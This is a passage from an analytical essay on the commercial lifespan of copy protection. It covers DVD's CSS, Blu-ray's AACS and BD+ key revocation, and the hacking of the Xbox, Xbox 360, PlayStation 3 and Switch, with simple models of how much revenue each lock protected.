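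The lawsuits did not get rid of DeCSS. Early demands to internet providers led to the removal of a considerable share of the known copies, according to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court. But around the time a California judge turned down an early request from the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses CSS, more than 10,000 sites were offering the code, according to a Reuters report cited by Sound & Vision. After the New York injunction, *2600* removed its copy and linked to other people's. By July 2000 its list had nearly 500 entries. Volunteers still maintain a free software library that decrypts DVDs, and released a new version in July 2026.

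Companies were much easier to control than volunteers. A manufacturer needed a licence to build a DVD player, and the licence set what the player could do. Seltzer describes how the association went to court against Kaleidescape, which sold an $8,000 home film server, and in 2009, ten years after DeCSS, stopped RealNetworks from building a cheaper one. An ordinary family could get a decryption program from the internet, but could not easily buy a cheap, legal machine that copied discs at the press of a button.

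Regional coding suggests that retailers and customers routinely got round a restriction when doing so was easy. Studios coded each disc for the part of the world where they sold it, and players were supposed to reject discs from elsewhere. Seltzer notes that owners of many early players could switch the restriction off with a few presses on the remote control. Johansen testified that Norwegian shops usually had someone modify players before selling them.

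The studios' control over players may also have lost them some of the revenue it was supposed to protect. Seltzer contrasts the DVD with the music CD, which had no encryption. Independent developers used the CD's openness to build portable players, home music servers and much else, but watching a DVD had barely changed since 1997. Better devices might have led people to buy more films.

Buying a DVD was easy and increasingly cheap. The average price of a player had fallen to $129 by December 2002. *Diagnosing the DVD Disappointment* (Coplan, 2006), a business school paper, reports that players reached 70% of American homes with a television in six years, compared with twelve for the video recorder. Total spending on home video, including tapes, rose from $12.8 billion in 1999 to $24.5 billion in 2004, so the DVD greatly expanded the market as well as replacing videotape sales.

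The spread of players explains the timing of the boom better than anything about the lock does, and it may also explain why the boom ended. Disc shipments grew by about 50% in 2004 but only 9% in 2005, and Coplan attributes the slowdown mainly to most homes already having a player. He accepts that piracy may have contributed, but his figures don't show how much. The average owner bought about 20 discs a year in 1999 and about 14 in mid-2005, a decline that either fading novelty or copying could explain.

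### What sales might have been with an unbroken lock

The DVD shows that a format can succeed commercially even if its lock is broken before the commercial window ends. On a cryptography mailing list, Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, gave DVDs as his example of cracks that do not strongly affect revenue. The sales figures rule out a collapse but not a large loss, because the boom would have looked much the same either way. Suppose that copying made possible by DeCSS and its successors reduced DVD purchases by 10% from 2000 to 2008. The studios would have lost about $12 billion, and without that copying, sales in 2006 would have been $18.4 billion instead of $16.6 billion.

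Volckmann could compare cracked games with uncracked ones, but CSS allows no such comparison because every film that used it lost its protection at the same time. Blu-ray later used replaceable keys, so a new film's protection depended less on whether earlier discs had been cracked. Even if CSS had never been broken, pirated films could still have come from other sources. Seltzer cites a 2003 study by Simon Byers and colleagues that found insiders were behind more than three quarters of leaks, many of which happened before the DVD came out.

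Enforcement was expensive too. Allen (2007) replied to Ian G in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?* that money spent on enforcement comes straight out of profit. Other losses would not show up in DVD sales. Sound & Vision reported that the break helped delay the first players for DVD-Audio, a new music format.

The lock may have been most valuable before anyone broke it. In February 2000, explaining his first injunction in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the U.S. District Court judge wrote that CSS had "facilitated enormous growth" in the use of DVDs for selling films. By then more than 4,000 films were available on DVD in the United States, and over 40 new titles were arriving each month. If the studios would have held those films back without a lock they trusted, CSS helped create the market that later flourished despite the broken lock. That would be a real benefit,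 but it required the studios to trust the lock only until they had committed to the format.

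## Blu-ray: replaceable keys and the selling life of each film

The DVD's keys were fixed, so a single break unlocked every film released afterwards. Disney, Warner, Sony, Toshiba, Microsoft and several other companies set up the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) so that protection for high-definition discs could be restored after a break. Both Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD used AACS from 2006. Its licensing body could change the keys on new discs, and attackers would have to start again.

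Because Blu-ray keys can be replaced, each film has its own commercial window instead of sharing one with the whole format. A Blu-ray film released just after a change of keys starts with working copy protection, unlike a DVD released after DeCSS. The value of that protection depends on whether the film earns most of its money before the next break.

### How the authority excludes a player

Every licensed player holds secret device keys. Each disc contains an encrypted film and a block of data that a licensed player uses, together with its device keys, to work out the key to that film. Anyone who extracts a player's device keys can write a program that opens discs in the same way. The licensing authority can respond by changing the block on future discs so that the leaked keys don't work on them. It cannot change discs that have already been pressed, so the leaked keys will always open those.

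Honest owners of the same player also need new keys, or they can't watch new films. Most attacks were on software players for PCs, and all copies of one version shared the same keys, so excluding those keys would have cut off everyone using that version at once. The authority's first response took months, and Edward Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote many of the CITP posts, explained why in CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). The makers of the players first had to issue free updates with new keys, and they had to restructure their programs so that attackers couldn't find those keys by repeating their old analysis. One reader disagreed and blamed slow coordination between the studios, the authority, the software makers and the disc factories.

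Alex Halderman reported in CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) that the licence entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice before the authority excluded their keys. He thought that even with a shorter notice period, making new master discs and shipping copies to shops would take at least several weeks.

### When excluding a key can backfire

Halderman also argued in CITP's series that the authority should sometimes leave a compromised key active. An attacker might extract one player's device keys, keep them secret, and publish only the keys to a few films each week. If the authority identifies that player and excludes it, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them, which would let others unlock every disc released so far. If the authority does nothing, the attacker goes on unlocking a few films and the others stay protected.

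The choice depends on how much the older discs are still worth. If studios release films at a steady rate and the protectable value of each decays exponentially, the remaining value of all the discs already on sale equals L weeks' worth of new releases. With an L of 3 weeks, the authority has little to lose by provoking the attacker, but with an L of 12 weeks it has four times as much to lose. One reader believed that most of a film's revenue came in the first days and weeks, and so expected the authority to exclude keys without much hesitation.

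Another reader pointed out that the studios would disagree about when the authority should exclude the key. A studio whose film was still locked and selling well would want the authority to wait, while one about to release a blockbuster would want the key excluded immediately.

### Felten's model of the contest

In early 2007, Felten described the contest between the authority and the attackers in a simple model, also published by CITP. It makes five assumptions:

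1. Studios release discs at a constant rate, and each disc's protectable value decays from its release with time constant L.
2. The attackers act as one and want to destroy as much of that value as they can.
3. They compromise a new player every C days on average. Success comes at random, with the same chance every day however long they have been trying.
4. They can use a compromised player to wipe out the remaining protectable value of any discs already released.
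5. Once they have done so, the authority can exclude that player from all later discs.

The attackers then have to decide when to use a key. If they use it the day after the authority has excluded their last one, they unlock only a day's worth of new discs and lose the key for future ones. If they wait, more discs come out that the key can open, but the studios earn money from those discs in the meantime. Felten found that the attackers do best by waiting until a "release window" of length R has passed since the last exclusion, then using the key on everything. If they have no key by then, they use the next one as soon as they find it. R depends on L and C in a complicated way, but the result is simple:

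share kept by the studios ≈ C/(C + L)

Felten left out his derivation, but a single film gives the same expression. Suppose the break arrives at a random time t after the film's release, with mean C. The share protected by a break at a known time t is 1 − exp(−t/L), as before. Averaging this over all possible break times gives:

∫₀^∞ (1/C) · exp(−t/C) · [1 − exp(−t/L)] dt = 1 − L/(C + L) = C/(C + L)

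We can also see this by picking one dollar of the film's protectable revenue at random. The dollar arrives after L weeks on average, and the break comes after C weeks on average. The studio keeps the dollar if it arrives before the break, which has probability C/(C + L). The result also holds for a steady stream of films because the attackers' chance of success is the same every day. If they use every key as soon as they find it, each new film faces an average wait of C weeks until the next break, whatever its release date.

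If attackers need 3 weeks to compromise a player and L is 12 weeks, the studios keep 3/15, or 20%, of the protectable value. If attackers need 12 weeks and L is 3, the studios keep 12/15, or 80%. Waiting for the best moment helps the attackers only slightly. For attackers who never hold more than one unused key, the best R with the slow-selling films is about two and a half weeks, which reduces the studios' share from 20% to about 18%. With the fast-selling films, the best R is between four and five weeks, which reduces the share from 80% to about 79%.

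Random break times reduce the protection from a strong lock more than from a weak one. If L is 3 weeks, a lock that holds for exactly 12 weeks after every release protects 98% of the value, but one that holds for 12 weeks on average protects only 80%, because some breaks come early. If C is 3 weeks and L is 12 weeks, the figures are 22% and 20%.

The model is generous to the studios in one important way, because it lets the authority exclude a player as soon as attackers use its keys. In practice there is a delay, D, during which new films come out with a lock that is already broken. If attackers start looking for their next key only when the new discs appear, the studios' share becomes:

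[C/(C + L)] · [C/(C + D)]

If D is 13 weeks, roughly the ninety days in the licence, the 20% falls to about 4% and the 80% to 38%. Attackers do even better if they use the delay to find another key.

Felten guessed that C would be weeks, well short of the months he assumed for L, which he called bad news for AACS.

### What the readers objected to

In the model, the studios' share is zero if C is zero, although they still valued the DVD's lock after it was broken. The reader who raised this proposed splitting the protectable value into two parts. Even a broken lock secures the first part, w, because using the break is a nuisance. Only a working lock secures the rest. The studios' share is then w + (1 − w) · C/(C + L). If w is half, C is 3 weeks and L is 12 weeks, their share is 60% instead of 20%.

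Nobody in the discussion could measure w, but there is some reason to think it was small. In May 2007 Felten argued in Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* that a leaked AACS key had almost no effect on copyright infringement, because using the key took skill and a lot of work and there were easier ways to get the same films. A nuisance protects little revenue if people can download a free copy that somebody else has made. But Felten's argument also implies that the protectable value was small to begin with, since many of those people could have found a copy even if AACS had held.

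The reader who suggested an L of only two or three weeks was implicitly more optimistic about AACS. With a C of 3 weeks, an L of 3 weeks would raise the studios' share from 20% to 50%. But that suggestion was based on a sales chart, which is weak evidence because a film drops off the chart when ten others outsell it and may still be selling well. L may also depend on what the attackers do. Another reader, Michael Kleber, noted that if people knew the keys would appear regularly, some would wait for them, which would move revenue from before the break to after it.

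Assuming that value is spread evenly over the films probably makes the lock look more effective than it is. One commenter expected a few hits to account for most of the value. If so, attackers could ignore minor releases, save a key for a blockbuster, and do much more damage than one would expect from the average figures.

Several people also doubted that attackers cared about studio revenue. Some attackers wanted to watch films on unapproved equipment, some enjoyed the challenge, and companies wanted to sell copying software. These motives make little difference to the studios, which lose nearly as much when someone publishes every key immediately for fun as when an attacker chooses the most damaging moment.

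### New AACS keys that arrived too late

The first discs with AACS went on sale in April 2006. In late December, a hobbyist called Muslix64 showed how to extract the keys to individual films. By mid-January 2007, according to CITP, websites claimed to have keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those Amazon sold. The break was still partial, since each key opened one film. On 13 February, another hobbyist, Arnezami, completed it by publishing a key that opened every Blu-ray and HD DVD disc then in existence.

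CITP noted that the authority could have limited the damage by using different sets of keys on different discs, because Arnezami would then have had to extract and publish many of them. His key also resolved Halderman's dilemma for the time being, since restraint could no longer protect any of the older discs.

The designers of both formats expected such cracks, as Schneier observed in *More AACS Cracking* (2007), but it was not yet clear how well the formats would recover. On 16 April, AACS LA announced in *RESPONSE TO REPORTS OF ATTACKS ON AACS TECHNOLOGY* (2007) that it had expired the keys of the affected software players and that customers could get new keys through an online update. Felten guessed that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the new software.

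The first discs to exclude the old keys were due in shops on 22 May. Some customers got copies a few days early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked. But on 17 May SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its program AnyDVD to copy the new discs. According to TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked*, it worked on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy. SlySoft had apparently extracted the keys of a different player some time before and kept them secret until the authority had excluded all the others. SlySoft therefore did not need to attack the updated software, so Felten's guess about it made no difference. On 23 May, a day after the discs' release, someone posted a key for them in the comments on the Princeton blog.

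Richard E. Doherty, a Microsoft executive closely involved with the authority, said he still had complete faith in the system and stressed that the original attack had been on certain software players (DVDBack23, 2007, *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*). That is a fair defence of the encryption itself, which nobody had broken, but it offered studios little reassurance because a copy made with a stolen key is as good as one made by breaking the cipher.

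The same thing happened with later sets of keys. The table gives the main dates up to August 2008. The authority never used some of the version numbers.

| AACS version | First discs | Public break | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | about 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | none |
| 4 | October 2007 | 30 October 2007 | a few weeks at most |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
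| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | none |

CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* quotes SlySoft as saying that the fourth version "was expected to be unbreakable". Hobbyists took about six months to publish keys for some versions from the autumn of 2008. But the new keys did not protect films for that long, because SlySoft announced in December 2008 that its program could copy every commercial Blu-ray disc.

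### BD+ and the ten-year forecast

Blu-ray had a second copy-protection system, BD+, which HD DVD lacked. Cryptography Research, an American security company, designed it to work on top of AACS. Each protected disc carries a small program that runs inside the player, checks the player for tampering, and repairs parts of the film that the studio deliberately corrupted. A copy made without running the program has damaged pictures or sound. Because the program is on the disc, a studio can use a different one for its next film.

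In July 2007 Richard Doherty, an analyst at the Envisioneering Group, reportedly said that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years" and that any breach would affect only one film and one player. SlySoft was soon repeating the quotation with pleasure, but it is second-hand, because Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* took it from a forum post about a magazine article.

The first BD+ discs came out in October 2007. In November, when only two films had the new lock, iTnews' *BD+ encryption cracked already* reported that some AnyDVD users could copy them. The break was partial because the copies played only in one version of one software player. On 19 March 2008, about five months after the first discs, SlySoft released a version of AnyDVD that removed BD+ from most films. Bender (2008), in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes*, noted glitches with *Robocop*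 and *Sunshine*. *Hitman*, the newest title, was still fully protected. In its announcement, reproduced by CDRLabs, SlySoft pointed out that only eight months had passed since Doherty's forecast.

Doherty was also wrong about the extent of the damage, since one program opened almost the whole catalogue. But he was an analyst, so his ten years can't be treated as the vendor's target. Audioholics reports that BD+ was at first "claimed to be impenetrable" and later claimed to be impenetrable for at least ten years, but it doesn't name anyone else who made the claim. The designers seem to have had a more modest aim. According to BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008), they made BD+ extensible because they expected attackers to crack any given version. By that standard it partly succeeded, because new versions locked SlySoft out for a while. There is no record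 of how long each version had to hold for the studios to count it as a success.

Sources disagree about how long the revised versions lasted. A second version appeared around May 2008 on the film *Jumper*. TechSpot says SlySoft broke it "shortly thereafter", but other accounts say SlySoft took several months. SlySoft broke a third version on 29 December 2008, earlier than the expected February date, as TweakTown's *SlySoft defeats Blu-ray's BD+ DRM scheme again* (2008) reported. TechSpot says this version had been out for only a month, but AnyDVD users had complained about new BD+ discs since early November, nearly eight weeks before SlySoft broke it. A fourth version appeared on *Australia* on 13 February 2009. SlySoft could copy that film five weeks later, but several others, including *Slumdog Millionaire*, remained locked.

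The repeated changes altered how copying software was sold. BetaNews reported that SlySoft, which had charged €79 for AnyDVD HD with lifetime updates, was switching to annual subscriptions from the end of 2008, apparently to pay for cracking each new version of the protection. Anyone who wanted to copy recent Blu-ray films then had to keep paying, whereas a free program was enough for DVDs. This gave the studios some of the nuisance value that Felten's reader had described, at least until free tools caught up.

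Paying customers also had trouble. After the 2008 revision, some users reported that legitimate discs would not play. One of Felten's readers had already found a leaflet in a new Blu-ray box set of *Planet Earth* warning that the player might need a software update. Any sales lost this way reduce the benefit of the lock.

BD+ may have been most useful before anyone broke it. According to Digital Trends, it was a major factor in Twentieth Century Fox's decision to support Blu-ray. Winning a large studio during a format war greatly helped the companies behind Blu-ray, and the later break did not undo that. The DVD's copy protection may have helped its format in the same way.

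### Estimating C from the record

The gaps between these dates are a poor estimate of C. The five AACS breaks in the table were 13 to 24 weeks apart, with an average of 20. The gaps were long mainly because the authority was slow to change its keys, and attackers had no need for another break while the last one still worked on every new film. Using 20 weeks for C and four weeks for L would give the studios 83% of the protectable value, but that figure would be misleading.

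A better measure is how long each new version held after its first discs came out. The four AACS versions after the original lasted an average of about a week at most. That agrees with Felten's guess that C would be weeks, though if anything his guess was too high. The first discs with new keys came out an average of 19 to 20 weeks after a break. With a C of 1 week, a D of 19 weeks and an L of 4 weeks, the adjusted formula gives a studio share of about 1%. L has little effect on the result, since an L of 2 weeks still gives less than 2%.

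The films released before February 2007 did much better. A disc released in April 2006 had eight months before even its individual key could leak. With an L of 12 weeks, that was long enough to earn 95% of its protectable value. But there were few of these films, and few people owned a player. From February to October 2007, anyone with the right software could copy each new film on the day it came out, unless the disc also had BD+.

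The first version of BD+ went unbroken for about five months, and the later versions with clear dates went unbroken for four to eight weeks. The table shows C/(C + L) for a range of values, without allowing for delay.

| Time to compromise C | L = 2 weeks | L = 4 weeks | L = 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (later AACS versions) | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 4 weeks (BD+, low estimate) | 67% | 50% | 25% |
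| 8 weeks (BD+, high estimate) | 80% | 67% | 40% |

The delay matters for BD+ too. If the third version appeared in early November 2008, it held for almost eight weeks, then new films had no effective protection for six and a half weeks until the fourth version arrived. Assuming a steady flow of BD+ films and an L of four weeks, BD+ protected about 31% of their value over the whole period. The share is 15% if L is 12 weeks and 41% if L is 2 weeks. If TechSpot is right that the third version was only a month old when SlySoft broke it, these shares fall by roughly half.

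Protection also varied widely between films, which the averages don't show. With an L of four weeks, a film released on the first day of that version kept about 86% of its protectable value, while one released in early January kept none. A studio that could release its biggest films just as a new version came out would have done far better than average.

Replacing keys therefore helped only when the studios could do it at least as fast as attackers could find new ones. BD+ came closer to this than AACS, partly because a studio could change the program on a disc without waiting for every player to get new keys, but it still needed continued revision. By July 2011, when Irdeto bought BD+, seven years before it bought Denuvo, others besides SlySoft were selling programs that removed it. CDRinfo's *Irdeto Acquires BD+ Technology for Blu-ray* (2011) described AACS as having "a history of security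 breaches and hacks".

The 4K version of Blu-ray uses an updated system, AACS 2.0. The software seller DVDFab has claimed that it can decrypt these discs, according to a CDRinfo headline. The authority was still issuing new key blocks in 2022. DVDFab's claim is not enough to estimate C for 4K films, because it does not show how many of them its program opened or how soon after release.

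## Consoles broken while they were still selling

Film studios could put new keys on their next Blu-ray disc, but a console maker sells much the same machine for years, and every new game has to run on consoles customers already own. The maker can fix some flaws with software updates and change the hardware in future consoles, but these fixes often come too late for consoles already sold. Attackers broke the original Xbox, the Xbox 360, the PlayStation 3 and the Nintendo Switch before each had reached half of its eventual sales.

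### How many games repay a console

The revenue at stake comes mostly from games. In *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, a 2002 conference talk on the original Xbox, the MIT researcher Andrew Huang estimated that Microsoft lost $100–200 on every console and had to make up the difference from games and services. Microsoft earned about $7 on a game from another publisher and three to four times as much on one of its own. Huang estimated that an owner had to buy about 20 games, worth more than $1,000, before Microsoft broke even.

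Huang said the security had to be a strong enough deterrent that owners would buy $1,000 in games, or $200 in game services, over the console's lifetime. This criterion sets no time limit, so a lock can fail within months and still meet it if enough owners keep buying games. Huang said the goal was not cryptographic security for its own sake, and that an economic or legal barrier would be deterrent enough.

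The figure of twenty games looks cautious. Huang assumed that people bought one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers, which gives Microsoft an average of $12–14 per game. At that rate, 7 to 17 games would cover a loss of $100–200. Microsoft was still well short of recovering that loss when the console was first broken. Microsoft (2002) reported selling 3.9 million consoles and 20 million games in the first eight months. That is about five games per console, worth $60–70 to Microsoft at Huang's margins.

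Huang's criterion also implies a limit on how many owners can stop paying. Suppose an ordinary owner buys G games over the console's life, the maker needs an average of N games per console to break even, and a share m of owners modify their consoles and never buy a game. The maker breaks even if:

(1 − m) · G ≥ N, or m ≤ 1 − N/G

If the maker needs to sell 20 games per console (N) and ordinary owners buy 25 (G), it can afford to lose 20% of owners. If it needs to sell only 12, it can afford to lose 52%. If ordinary owners buy only the 20 games it needs, it can't afford to lose any. People who bought a subsidised Xbox to use as a cheap Linux computer also count towards m, because Microsoft lost money on them even though they copied no games.

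Huang gave this talk as an outsider to Microsoft, after extracting the console's secret key himself. His $1,000 is therefore his own estimate of what the lock had to achieve, and it doesn't show that Microsoft set that target in advance.

### How the four locks failed

Microsoft launched the original Xbox in November 2001. Every console contained the same secret key, so extracting it from one was enough to undermine all of them. The key travelled unencrypted between two chips. Huang recorded it with custom equipment and described the work in a memo dated 26 May 2002.

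Modchips, small circuits that owners solder into a console to bypass its checks, were appearing at the same time. The Register's *Xbox hackers take legal advice followed by an early bath* (2002) dates the first working one, the Xtender, to May. In a Stanford student project, Vogel and Espinosa (2007) say that a rival called the Enigmah went on sale on 27 May for about $65, although The Register reported that a group called Enigmah-X gave up its project in June.

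It is less clear when people could first play copied games. The South China Morning Post's *Mod-kits lay open world of options for Xbox* reported that shops in Hong Kong were selling modified consoles that could play them. But according to Hackaday's *How the Xbox Was Hacked* (2018), playing copies was only a promise at first, because PCs could not read or copy Xbox discs. Early customers mostly used the chips to play legal imports. May 2002 is therefore the earliest plausible date for playing copied games.

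At least 83% of Xbox sales came after the console was broken. Microsoft's total was 3.9 million consoles at the end of the financial year in which modchips appeared, and comparisons in Game Developer put the final total between 22.5 and 25 million. CNN Money (2002) reported that the 3.9 million fell well short of Microsoft's target of up to 6 million for that year. The chips came too late in the year to explain the shortfall.

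The Xbox 360, launched in November 2005, had much stronger security, but its disc drive was a weak point. In 2006 hackers replaced the drive's software so it accepted copied discs. They did not need to defeat the console's check for approved software, because a copied game is still Microsoft-approved software. Running unapproved software required a separate method, which took about a year.

The widely repeated table of break times in Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010) leaves out the Xbox 360 drive hack, which let people play copied games. It lists the console as broken after twelve months, with leaked keys, but not piracy, as the effect. Several readers objected that people had been playing copied games all along. Felix Domke, who had worked on the hack that the table did include, replied that the drive hack dated from 2006 and perhaps deserved its own row. The drive hack was clearly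 the break that mattered for Microsoft's game revenue.

Microsoft had sold about 25 million Xbox 360s after three years and more than 80 million by the time it stopped production in April 2016, according to Fortune's *Microsoft Quits Xbox 360 Production* (2016). At least 69% of sales therefore came after the drive hack, and probably much more. Microsoft's target for June 2006 was 4.5 to 5 million consoles (Esselbach, 2006, *600,000 Xbox 360 units sold in U.S.*). Even if it had sold twice that target before the hack, nearly 88% of sales would have come later.

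The PlayStation 3's restrictions lasted much longer. Sony launched the console in November 2006 with an option to install Linux, which gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own software. In September 2009 Sony began selling a slimmer model without that option. In January 2010 George Hotz published an attack on the hypervisor, the layer of software that controls what the rest of the system can access, but it did not lead directly to a working hack of the console. In August 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak caused the commercially important break by letting owners play copied games.

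In December 2010 the group fail0verflow showed that Sony had used the same number in every digital signature, when each needed a fresh random one. This allowed outsiders to calculate Sony's private signing key. Hotz then published the key, and Prado notes that Sony could not easily revoke it. *The Sony PlayStation 3 hack deciphered* (Borza, 2011) describes the PS3 hack as a series of attacks in which each success helped with the next.

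Steil argues that the PS3 lasted because Sony had given the people most likely to attack it what they wanted. fail0verflow gave a similar reason for its work, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan et al., 2010) puts the PS3's survival at four years from launch, or twelve months from when Sony closed it to Linux. By the second count, it lasted no longer than the Xbox 360.

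This explanation is incomplete. PSJailbreak was a commercial product used mainly to play copied games, and Steil concedes that piracy seems to have been a key motive. Some of his readers also doubted that anyone could have developed PSJailbreak in the few months after April 2010, when Sony removed the Linux option from existing consoles. Still, as with Denuvo, how long the lock lasted probably depended on how many capable people were trying to break it as well as on how strong it was.

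Sony had sold over 35 million PS3s by December 2010, according to the announcement of the talk by bushing and colleagues. The eventual total was about 87 million, so roughly 60% of sales came after PSJailbreak.

The Switch is the hardest test of whether a console needs a lasting lock. Nintendo launched it in March 2017, and in April 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed the unrepairable flaw in its start-up code, which owners could exploit without soldering. By mid-2018 a group called Team Xecuter was selling a product that loaded copied games. Nintendo had sold about 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018 and has since sold more than 150 million. It did not launch a successor until June 2025.

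The table counts sales from the first break that allowed copied games. The shares are estimates because the available sales figures don't match the exact dates of the breaks.

| Console | Launch | First public break | Copied games on ordinary units | Successor's launch | Unit sales after the break | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | May 2002 at the earliest | November 2005 | at least 83% | Same secret key in every console |
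| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 (disc drive) | 2006 | November 2013 | at least 69%, probably near 90% | Replaceable software in the disc drive |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 (partial), August 2010 | August 2010 | November 2013 | roughly 60% | Flaw in the handling of USB devices |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | mid-2018 | June 2025 | about 88% | Flaw in permanent start-up code |

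### Game revenue arrives later than console sales

Most console sales come late. Microsoft executive Mindy Mount told investors that more than three quarters of a console's sales come at a price of $199 or lower, according to Game Developer. The Xbox 360 reached that price almost three years after launch. By her figure, a lock that holds only until the price drops to $199 has covered less than a quarter of unit sales.

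Game revenue comes later still, because people go on buying games for consoles they already own. Suppose a maker sells consoles at a steady rate for S years, and every owner buys games at a steady rate until the end of that period. Game sales then grow in proportion to the number of consoles in use, and the share of game revenue earned before a break at time T is:

share earned before the break = (T/S)²

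If a lock breaks after one year of an eight-year run, the maker has sold 12.5% of its consoles but earned only 1.6% of its game revenue. If it breaks halfway through, the figures are 50% and 25%. The PS3's lock lasted about 54% of the time until its successor arrived, which would correspond to 29% of game revenue.

The formula probably exaggerates the difference, since people tend to buy more games when a console is new to them. If they bought every game on the same day as the console, the share of game revenue earned before the break would equal the share of consoles sold. The true share of game revenue is presumably between that figure and the formula's result, so the table probably understates how much game revenue was still to come.

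But revenue that arrives after a break is only at risk from copying, not necessarily lost. The maker's loss depends on how many owners can use the break, how many of them do, and how many fewer games they then buy.

### Why most owners went on buying games

The first Xbox modchips were difficult to install. Tumbleson (2021) says they needed about 30 soldered connections and a novice had a high chance of ruining the console. For this reason, analysts quoted by Tech Monitor in 2002 saw little threat to Microsoft.

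Their argument was sound for an owner working alone at home, but one skilled person could modify consoles for hundreds of customers. The Hong Kong shops were already selling Xboxes with the chip installed, and mail-order sites offered them worldwide. Later chips needed far fewer wires, and flaws in how some games read saved files let owners run unapproved software without a chip. A maker that relies on its console being difficult to break should therefore expect this protection to weaken over time.

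Online services also deter hacking. Prado points out that people who hack a PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's online network, a loss that outweighs the benefits of the hack for anyone who values online play. Sony used the same leverage on PS3 owners in April 2010, when they could keep playing online only if they installed the update that removed Linux. Nintendo has also banned hacked Switches from its network.

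Bans work only if the maker can detect the modification. One of Steil's readers complained that the people behind the Xbox 360 drive hack kept writing new versions to avoid Microsoft's bans. A ban also does little to deter someone who plays alone, or who keeps one console for copied games and another for online play. But a copied disc can't replace online services, which bring in revenue of their own. Huang had allowed for this when he accepted $200 in services as an alternative to $1,000 in games.

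The law had some effect on people selling chips. Enigmah-X said it had stopped after talking to lawyers, and Sony forced the company behind the PlayStation 2's Messiah chip to shut down its activities before it could release the chip. But factories in the Far East were soon mass-producing Messiah chips, and several British businesses and individuals stocked and installed them.

The best available count of people who modified their consoles is for the Nintendo Wii, which hackers broke within about a month of its 2006 launch. In their 2010 talk, bushing and colleagues reported that their Homebrew Channel, a free program for starting unofficial software, had 1 million users among 73 million consoles, or about 1.4%. The true share of modified Wiis must have been higher, because the figure may well miss owners who put chips in the disc drive instead. Even if the true share was five times as high,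 at 7%, a maker could afford the loss under Huang's criterion as long as ordinary owners bought at least 8% more games than the maker needed to break even.

The 1.4% figure is also a worldwide average, so the share of owners who stopped paying could be much larger in some countries. A Brazilian reader of Steil's article described console piracy in Brazil as traditionally rampant, and thought it might be declining because PS3 owners had been forced to buy their games. That is one person's impression, from before PSJailbreak had had much time to spread.

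### Revised hardware limits a break to older consoles

A maker that can't repair the consoles it has already sold can still fix the flaw in the ones it builds next. Of the 73 million Wiis sold by late 2010, only about 30 million had the vulnerable version of a key piece of start-up code. In 2011, hackers found a way to disrupt the Xbox 360's start-up checks with a precisely timed electrical pulse. No software update could prevent this, so Microsoft changed the hardware in later consoles.

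The Switch was also broken in 2018, before 88% of its sales, but in August 2019 Nintendo introduced a model with a revised processor that did not have the flaw. Nintendo had sold a little under 40 million Switches by then, so the flaw affects at most about a quarter of all the consoles sold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the owners who can use a break do so, and that they then buy half as many games as before. If every Switch were vulnerable, Nintendo would lose 5% of its game sales. If only a quarter were, it would lose about 1.25%, or somewhat more if early buyers are the keenest players. The revision would therefore prevent about three quarters of the loss, even though it came more than a year after the break.

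Not every hardware revision stops attackers. *Security*, a university lecture by Witchel, explains that Microsoft changed the secret key and replaced a faulty check in the second version of the original Xbox. But the new check relied on a cipher unsuitable for the purpose, and attackers got past it too. Modchip makers then produced new designs for later versions of the console, up to version 1.6. Modchips for the revised Switch models appeared in 2020, but they needed soldering, which put off many owners who could have used the original method.

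Huang warned that a key built into a chip is difficult to change because new chip designs are expensive and take a long time. A console maker therefore faces the same kind of delay as the Blu-ray authority did, and every console it sells in the meantime stays permanently vulnerable. But a film loses most of its value within weeks, while a console maker may still have several years of sales left when the revised model is ready.

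### Whether the lock has to hold for a generation

A console generation, which lasts from one model's launch to its successor's, seems a natural period for a lock to survive. The Xbox, Xbox 360 and Switch were open to copied games within about the first 15% of their generations, and the PS3 was just after the halfway point. The Xbox One did much better. Schneier notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that nobody defeated its start-up code until more than a decade after its release.

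It isn't clear that the makers of the four consoles meant their locks to last one generation, so it would be unfair to say they missed their own target. Huang, Steil and Prado all discuss what console locks are for, but none quotes a manufacturer on how long a lock had to last. Without a dated statement from a manufacturer, "one generation" remains a standard that outsiders apply afterwards.

A console can succeed commercially even if its lock fails while it is still selling. The Switch became one of the best-selling consoles ever although its lock failed after little more than a year. Among the three rivals of the late 2000s, the Wii's lock failed soonest after launch and the PS3's lasted longest, yet by December 2010 Nintendo had sold over 70 million Wiis, Microsoft over 40 million Xbox 360s and Sony over 35 million PS3s.

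These totals do not show that piracy is harmless. The consoles differed in price, games and launch date, and the promise of free games may persuade people to buy a console. If the maker sells that console at a loss, the extra sale adds to its losses. Huang's measure, games bought per console, would show the damage, whereas a count of consoles sold could make it look like success. One of Steil's readers blamed copying for the failure of Sega's Dreamcast, which could play copied games from ordinary recordable CDs without a modchip. The Dreamcast also had to compete with the PlayStation 2, but the reader's opinion is consistent with the idea that a break does more harm when anyone can use it.

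A lock that lasts until the successor's launch may not have covered the whole commercial window. Microsoft kept making Xbox 360s for well over two years after it launched the Xbox One, and owners of old consoles keep buying games.

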